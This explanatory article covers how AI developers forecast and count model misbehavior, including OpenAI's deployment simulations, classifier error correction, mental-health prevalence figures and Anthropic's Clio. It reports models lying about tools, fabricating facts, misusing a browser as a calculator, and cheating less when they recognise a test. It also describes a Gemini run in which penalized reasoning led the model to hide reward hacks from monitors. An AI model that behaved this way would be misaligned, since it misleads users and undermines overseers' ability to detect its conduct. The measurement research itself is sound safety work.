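The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. Among categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). The simulation was right in all seven cases that Challenging Prompts got right, and in five more, three of which concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change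 each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and Challenging Prompts 16 times (59%), a smaller advantage than 92% against 54%.

To measure errors in the rates themselves, the team used a factor that treats overestimates and underestimates alike:

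*error factor = the larger of (forecast ÷ observed) and (observed ÷ forecast)*

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 over all the forecasts, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast of either 15 or 6.67 has an error factor of 1.5. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

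For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate as the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and a median error factor of about 1.5 for both. Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation.

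The table shows some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
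| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast, and the results did not support it. For this test it used a score called negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. With *K* cases in *N* replies and a forecast rate *p*, the score per reply is

*−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N*

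and lower is better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast (p = 0.66). Its largest gain, on lying about tools, was almost exactly cancelled by its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking added another large loss.

The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The first comparison favors the simulation because it includes only categories where a forecast of no change was bound to be wrong.

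The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than Challenging Prompts is also weaker than the headline suggests. To turn the prompt scores into rates, the team fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. The simulation came closer to the actual rates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team does not call this result confirmatory, because it had corrected a mistake in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes. For the forecasts filed before release, the p-value was 0.13.

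Even so, a developer can use the simulation to get early warning of a change, which the no-change forecast can never provide. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, and a company that knew this a month before release could have trained the model further. But the simulation can also give false reassurance, as it did when it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half and they rose by a fifth.

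### The calculator error

The worst miss concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2:

*error factor = 35.2 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 21*

OpenAI's forecast was 17 cases per million replies, but the actual rate was 352 per million. Chance cannot explain the gap, because a simulation of 200,000 replies would be expected to produce three or four cases at the forecast rate and about 70 at the actual rate. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong. GPT-5.2's rate was 110 per million, so the simulation implied that the rate had fallen by about 85% when it had roughly tripled.

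There are two ways for a forecast like this to go wrong. The environment may be unrealistic, for example because the simulated browser does not behave like the real one. Or the traffic may have shifted, because people ask the new model for different things than they asked the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on its own conversations, which they could do only after its release. This gave them a rate between the forecast and the observation:

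*forecast ÷ observed = (simulated rate on old conversations ÷ simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations ÷ observed rate)*

The first ratio measures the shift in traffic, since only the conversations differ and the environment stays the same. The second measures the effect of the environment, since the conversations come from the same traffic. The two errors can offset each other. For example, if the shift in traffic halves the estimate and the environment raises it by 80%, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times the true rate, which looks accurate despite both errors.

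The environment caused most of the calculator error and most of the other large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the system they used to generate replies and the one that serves real users, which they have since fixed. If they are right, that is good news, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will ask. They will need later forecasts to check whether the fix worked.

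The small effect of shifted traffic may not last either. All four models were chat products from the same series, released within eight months. If a new model could book flights or run a business's accounts, people would send it requests that no old conversation contains. A model that becomes much better at writing phishing messages may also attract more fraudsters, and replaying last year's conversations cannot show this. The simulation estimates *p* in the product *N × p × q × s × c* for the mix of requests people already send, but it does not estimate how *N* will change.

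Rates also changed while a single model was in use, and for the typical category they changed more than they did between releases. OpenAI updated its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) during those weeks, which may explain part of the change. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period to get a broad mix, but now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

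The error factor doesn't account for how severe the misbehavior is. For sexual content involving minors, the forecast was 7.9 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 12.3, an error factor of only 1.6. That is still 44 more cases per million replies than forecast, and most people would consider these worse than several hundred cases of a model using a browser to do arithmetic.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit in step 3 works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, when OpenAI was not yet tracking it. When the researchers later simulated that release, the automated audit found the behavior, so it would have given warning beforehand. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They calculated that this rules out new kinds of misalignment more common than about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average,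 and the chance of fewer than ten is about half a percent. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behavior that occurs ten times or more. So far, the only evidence for this assumption is calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

### Models that notice the test

Forecasts from ordinary tests can also be too low because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a developer measured 7% in an obvious test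 and users then saw 34%, its forecast would be too low by a factor of almost five.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched that reasoning for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model is metagaming if it works out what a grader would like to see.

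The separate copy classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For the traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

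The written reasoning showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 stated that someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the two groups of alignment tests. Metagaming occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of those samples. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

This is strong evidence that replayed conversations look real to GPT-5.2, which is unsurprising because people wrote them for their own purposes. The comparison was easier than a real forecast, though, because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in the conversations it continued. In a forecast, an older model wrote those replies, and a new model might detect that the style is not its own.

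Simulations are harder to make realistic when the model acts as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools. It gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

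The team tested the setup on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent, Codex. A judge model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator ran without aids, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had all the aids. The judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might still have told the two apart. OpenAI used the method to forecast how agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, and found more misalignment than with GPT-5.4 in most categories.

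### A version for outsiders

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these forecasts because only OpenAI has the conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which other researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their anonymized conversations. Williams's team drew 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply.

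Forecasts made with WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, and those made with recent private data by a factor of 1.75. The WildChat forecasts also correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore tell a misbehavior that occurs once in 500 replies from one that occurs once in 20,000, but would often be wrong about whether a new model was slightly better or worse than the last.

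Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, which the graders use to judge misalignment. When the researchers hid it, the average error factor for those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

WildChat may work better for OpenAI's models than for others, because it consists of ChatGPT conversations. It also reflects how people used chatbots in 2023, which differs from how they use them now, and it is of little use for forecasting how a coding agent will behave. But an outsider can run the same conversations through models from several companies, which no company can do with a rival's private data. Williams and colleagues ask other developers to check how well public conversations predict their own models' behavior. They also suggest that developers publish their forecasts, and later the observed rates, in system cards.

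### Failures too rare to sample

Sampling works only for behaviors that occur often enough to turn up. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a simulation of a million includes at least one is

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%*

So nine times out of ten, the developer would see nothing. What it can conclude from seeing nothing follows from the same formula. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of zero cases in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

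*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After a million conversations without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in a million. That limit is 30 times the true rate in this example. If the product handled 100 million conversations a day, the failure would occur about 10 times a day, but the developer could not rule out 300 times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer would have to simulate about 30 million conversations.

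OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

As one remedy, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a filter picks out the riskiest 1% of conversations, and all the failures occur there. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations overall then happens once in 100,000 risky ones. A simulation of a million risky conversations would find about ten failures, and dividing their rate by 100 gives the rate for all traffic. This method would miss any failures outside the filter's 1%, which are likely to be the ones nobody expected.

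Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A request that a model refuses almost every time still has some small chance of getting a harmful answer, which they call the request's elicitation probability. The developer can measure it by sending the request many times, or by calculating the chance of a particular harmful text directly from the model. Even if all 1,000 requests in a test fail, the developer can then see which ones came closest to succeeding.

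The most dangerous request in a large set is usually more dangerous than the most dangerous one in a small set, and the researchers found that the increase follows a regular pattern. In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, although no request in the set of 1,000 succeeded more often than once in 10⁴.

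To make an actual forecast, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

*score = −ln(−ln p)*

They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. They extend the line to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods, explains why such a line often fits the top of a distribution.

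They tested this on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 requests per substance. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. This difference matters more for safety than average accuracy does, because a developer is more likely to release a dangerous model when the forecast is too low.

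Small chances can also add up. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%, even though no single request reliably gets the information.

The method has narrower uses than deployment simulation because the developer must know in advance which harmful answer to look for. It therefore cannot discover unexpected behavior such as calculator hacking. The forecast also depends heavily on which requests happened to be in the test, because it extends a line drawn through ten points. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that later requests would be of the same kind as those tested. A model wrote their requests, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. A forecast within a factor of ten is still more useful than a count of zero failures, because it helps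 a developer judge whether to expect a failure in the first week or the first decade.

### When the grader depends on the model's reasoning

Several of the categories in OpenAI's forecasts depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is false. If GPT-5.4 left that indication out of its reasoning in half of these cases, its measured rate would fall from 322 per 100,000 to 161, but it would deceive users just as often. Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release would not reveal the problem, because the same grader would miss such cases in both and the two rates would still match.

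Google has reported a case in which training had this effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which Google accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

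If the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and 126 at the end, it would have mentioned roughly 89 of the hacks at the start and 80 at the end. A grader that relied on the reasoning would have reported a 10% drop in hacking when hacking had risen by a quarter. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less often. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

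Models' written reasoning may become less informative even if every developer follows that rule. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Different parts of training improve each ability. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tracked the properties that make misbehavior detectable in the models they test before release. Their *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

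## Counting harmful conversations in live use

After releasing a model, a developer can count harmful conversations instead of forecasting them, but only the kinds it searches for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations users were having with ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show such signs in a week.

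### From a sample of traffic to a rate

To make such an estimate, staff choose a unit and a period, such as all messages in one week, and draw a random sample. They write a definition of what they are counting, with examples of borderline cases. For example, a student who writes that an exam is killing her should not count as suicidal, but someone who calmly asks how to write a will might, depending on what else he has said. A classifier then applies the definition to every item in the sample.

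Some classifiers are small and fast enough to run on live traffic. OpenAI uses classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. Other classifiers are large language models with written instructions, which cost more to run but can consider a whole conversation. OpenAI has also used AI judges to look for misaligned behavior across millions of conversations. The judges found problems that users had described, problems that showed only in a slight change in the user's tone, and some that users apparently had not noticed. A developer that counted only complaints would have missed many of these problems.

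People check some of what the classifier flags. When someone seems to be planning to hurt others, OpenAI sends the conversation to a small team that can ban the account and may inform the police if the threat is imminent. In 2025 the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

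Reviewers who only want to estimate a rate can read a random sample of a few hundred flagged messages, rather than all of them, to learn what share of the flags are right. They also need to read some messages the classifier did not flag, because those include the cases it missed.

### When most flags are false

In an invented example, a million messages contain 100 real cases. The classifier catches 99% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages:

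*true flags = 0.99 × 100 = 99*

*false flags = 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000*

*precision = 99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%*

The classifier judged 99.9% of the messages correctly, but about ten of every eleven flags are wrong because real cases are rare. A developer that published the raw flag rate would report 0.11% when the true rate is 0.01%. If one message in ten were a real case, the same classifier would produce 99,000 true flags and 900 false ones, for a precision of 99%.

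A developer that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them. Flags come from real cases that the classifier catches and from other messages that it wrongly flags, so

*flag rate = recall × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)*

and solving for the true rate gives

*true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (recall − false-flag rate)*

In the example, this is (0.1099% − 0.1%) ÷ (99% − 0.1%), or 0.01%, which is the true rate. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a slight error in the assumed false-flag rate has a large effect. If the developer assumed a rate of 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give 0.06%, about six times the true rate. If the developer assumed 0.11%, the estimate would fall just below zero. An error in recall matters much less here, since assuming 90% instead of 99% changes the estimate only from 0.010% to 0.011%.

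Reviewers have to read many messages to measure the false-flag rate precisely enough. The classifier would wrongly flag about ten of 10,000 messages that reviewers have confirmed as innocent. With a count of ten, the 95% interval for the false-flag rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which is wide enough to allow both of the mistakes above.

Checking the flagged messages directly is usually easier. If reviewers read 500 of the 1,100 flagged messages and find 45 real cases, precision is 9%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points. Multiplying the flag rate by precision and dividing by recall then gives a true rate between 0.007% and 0.013%.

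This method depends more on recall. If the classifier caught only half of the cases, the true rate would be twice as high, and about 100 missed cases would lie among the 999,000 unflagged messages. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those at random would expect to find one. They can improve the estimate by reading more of the messages that the classifier came close to flagging and giving each of these less weight. But they would still miss cases that the classifier scores as entirely harmless.

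### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

The true rate in the example, one message in 10,000, is also OpenAI's estimate for messages with possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (a state of extreme energy and poor judgment). The company published it in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), along with figures on suicide and on emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI described its work on each subject as a process of five steps:

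1. Define the problem by mapping the types of potential harm.
2. Begin to measure it, using tests, real conversations and research with users.
3. Validate the definitions and policies with outside experts in mental health and safety.
4. Mitigate the risks by training the model further and changing the product.
5. Continue measuring, to see whether the changes worked, and revise them where needed.

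For the first two steps, OpenAI staff wrote detailed guides, which the company calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice. The table shows the results. A reply is "undesired" if it does not fully comply with a taxonomy or, in the clinicians' row, if the clinicians judged it undesirable.

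| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users active in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliant replies in automated tests, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
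| Compliant replies in automated tests, new GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

OpenAI measured the changes in live traffic against the version of GPT-5 it had released on August 15, but the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. For psychosis and mania, the 65% is therefore an improvement over the August version of GPT-5, while the 39% is an improvement over GPT-4o. Some users show signs of more than one problem, so adding the columns would count them twice.

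Applied to more than 800 million weekly users, the percentages come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million with signs of unusual attachment, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. These figures are not based on diagnoses.

OpenAI called the rates its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially. It explained in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to achieve useful recall, and compared the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But OpenAI's post does not include the classifiers' precision, recall or any margins of error, so readers cannot tell whether 560,000 is accurate to within a tenth or could be several times too high or too low.

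### Why users, messages and test scores give different pictures

The share of users is several times the share of messages because most people in distress also write about other things. If 10,000 people each send 100 messages in a week, the rates for psychosis and mania correspond to seven people and 100 messages, or about 14 messages per person. The share of users would be 0.01% if one person sent all 100 messages, and 1% if 100 people sent one each. The share of messages is more useful for planning how many replies have to be safe, and the share of users is more useful for judging how many people might need help.

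OpenAI also defined the two suicide figures differently. It counted users whose conversations included explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, but it counted messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Dividing one figure by the other therefore would not give the number of such messages per user.

False flags affect user counts more, because one false flag can put a person in the wrong group. With a false-flag rate of 0.1% and independent errors, a healthy user who sends 100 messages has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of users is far below that, so its system must have a lower false-flag rate, require more than one sign, or check flagged users again before counting them.

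The count also depends on the period it covers. OpenAI gave only weekly figures, with 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania in a week. The total for a year could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

Like the Challenging Prompts, the automated tests consisted of difficult conversations, more than 1,000 in each, so their scores do not measure how often a model fails in live use. The earlier GPT-5's score of 27% on the psychosis and mania test does not mean that it failed almost three quarters of users with signs of these conditions. The share of undesired replies fell by 89% on this test, from 73% to 8%, but by 65% in live traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the reduction was 61% on the test and 65% in live traffic, so the tests do not always show the larger reduction.

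A percentage reduction in live traffic does not show how common undesired replies still are unless the starting rate is known, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If an earlier model gave undesired replies to 10% of a million messages about suicide, a 65% reduction would leave 35,000 such replies. If the earlier rate was 1%, it would leave 3,500. "Undesired" also covers any reply that falls short of full compliance, so one that omits a crisis line may count the same as one that encourages a delusion.

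Even experts often disagree about which replies are good. When clinicians rated the same reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, partly by chance. Two clinicians who each called 70% of replies desirable at random would agree on 58%. The ratings can still show that one model is better than another, because random disagreement tends to hide a difference rather than create one. But an automated score of 92% measures how well replies match OpenAI's taxonomy, and a clinician who disagreed with the taxonomy might give a much lower score.

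OpenAI also used the taxonomies to train the model and to grade it. A model can learn to include what a grader looks for, such as a suggestion to call a friend, without becoming equally good at helping. Platformer's writer noticed something similar in a sample reply from OpenAI, in which the model told a user that people could offer more than it could, then ended by asking what made talking with it feel easier or better than talking to people. He doubted that inviting a compliment was a good way to reduce attachment.

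### Criticism and later figures

Before the October post, Steven Adler, the former head of OpenAI's product safety team, warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes this warning and notes that OpenAI put the reduction of 65% to 80% in the post's subtitle. The criticism applies better to the reductions than to the prevalence figures, because a company that cared only about its image would have been unlikely to announce that over a million of its users a week show signs of suicidal intent. Outsiders could not check either kind of figure.

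The prevalence figures also do not show whether ChatGPT causes mental illness. Platformer points out that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. A chatbot with 800 million users would receive many messages from people in crisis even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health.

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release new data within six months to a year, to show whether the harms had become less common. OpenAI had already warned that its methods would keep changing and that later measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". If a later estimate for psychosis and mania were 0.05% instead of 0.07%, the cause could be a safer model, a stricter definition, a classifier that misses more cases, or a change in who uses ChatGPT. To separate these causes, OpenAI could run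 both the old and new classifiers on the new traffic, much as it kept its graders' instructions fixed for deployment simulation.

Two updates in 2026 included no new prevalence figures. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. If October's rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would have shown signs of psychosis or mania.

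OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes risks that become visible only across several conversations. A person might mention despair on Monday and on Thursday ask a question that seems harmless by itself. A classifier that counts harmful conversations by reading them one at a time will miss such cases. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, though OpenAI did not give the scores before and after.

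In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). In conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, almost half of the teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes (凤凰网, *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). OpenAI presented this as evidence that its measures work, but without a group that saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway.

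The same day, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, published a test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and that no alert came. OpenAI replied that a link can take hours to become active and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations led to an alert.

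If all the accounts had been working properly, zero alerts in 13 tests would mean, with 95% confidence, that the system alerts parents in fewer than about one in five such cases. The dispute over timing leaves fewer valid tests, which weakens this limit. OpenAI may also count a conversation in its statistics without considering it serious enough for an alert. The test is still a useful check on recall because the testers knew that every conversation contained a real warning sign.

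### Grouping conversations without reading them

Finding patterns that no classifier was built to detect requires reading the conversations themselves, but these can include private details about users' health, families and employers. Anthropic built a system called Clio to address this problem (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model reads the conversations, and analysts see only summaries of groups of conversations.

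The model first records a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software turns the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and sorts them into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and a summary, and arranges thousands of clusters under broader headings that an analyst can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

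Anthropic instructs the model at two stages to leave out private information. It also discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any remaining summary that contains private details. The team checked the results from 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. This is good evidence that the method protects privacy in ordinary conversations, but weaker evidence that it withstands attackers. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) later studied how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

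Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to show that people use Claude mostly for programming, writing and research, but not to count something rare. At an error rate of 6%, Clio would misplace 60,000 of a million conversations. If a category had only 100 real cases, a small share of those errors could outnumber them.

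For safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results to accounts. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that judged them one by one would have counted no violations. Together, the conversations revealed a spam network, which Anthropic banned.

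The team also used Clio to find its classifiers' mistakes. A model rated how concerning each conversation was. The researchers then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers wrongly flagged résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They missed many translations of sexually explicit material and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted roleplay on sensitive themes.

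These comparisons help a developer find where precision and recall are poor, but they assume the model's ratings are correct. If the model and the classifiers make the same mistake, the comparison will not reveal it. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

### Conversations that may distort a person's judgment

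In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio's approach to count a harm that is harder to define than suicidal intent. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Researchers can seldom tell from a chat log what somebody values, so the team mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an AI confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe potential for reality distortion.

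The team analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the AI, and treating it as an authority.

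Severe potential for reality distortion occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was less common, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

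An average over all traffic hides large differences between subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Programming made up about 40% of the traffic, so if programmers moved to another product, the overall rate would rise even if the remaining conversations stayed the same.

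In one check, the first model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, which alone may make the published rates up to about a tenth too low. In a second check, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's. But a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The check therefore shows little about how accurately the model separates moderate from severe cases, on which the headline figures depend. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the results as precise estimates.

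The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, a user had acted in a way that seemed to go against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, since many people never come back to report what they did. That is plausible, but false flags would inflate the figures. The higher rate is only about five in 10,000 conversations, so even a few wrong flags per 10,000 could account for much of it.

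The team looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, especially after May 2025. They also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects cannot explain all of the increase. But the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed. If better models gave users fewer technical failures to complain about, emotional conversations would make up a larger share of the rated ones without becoming more common overall.

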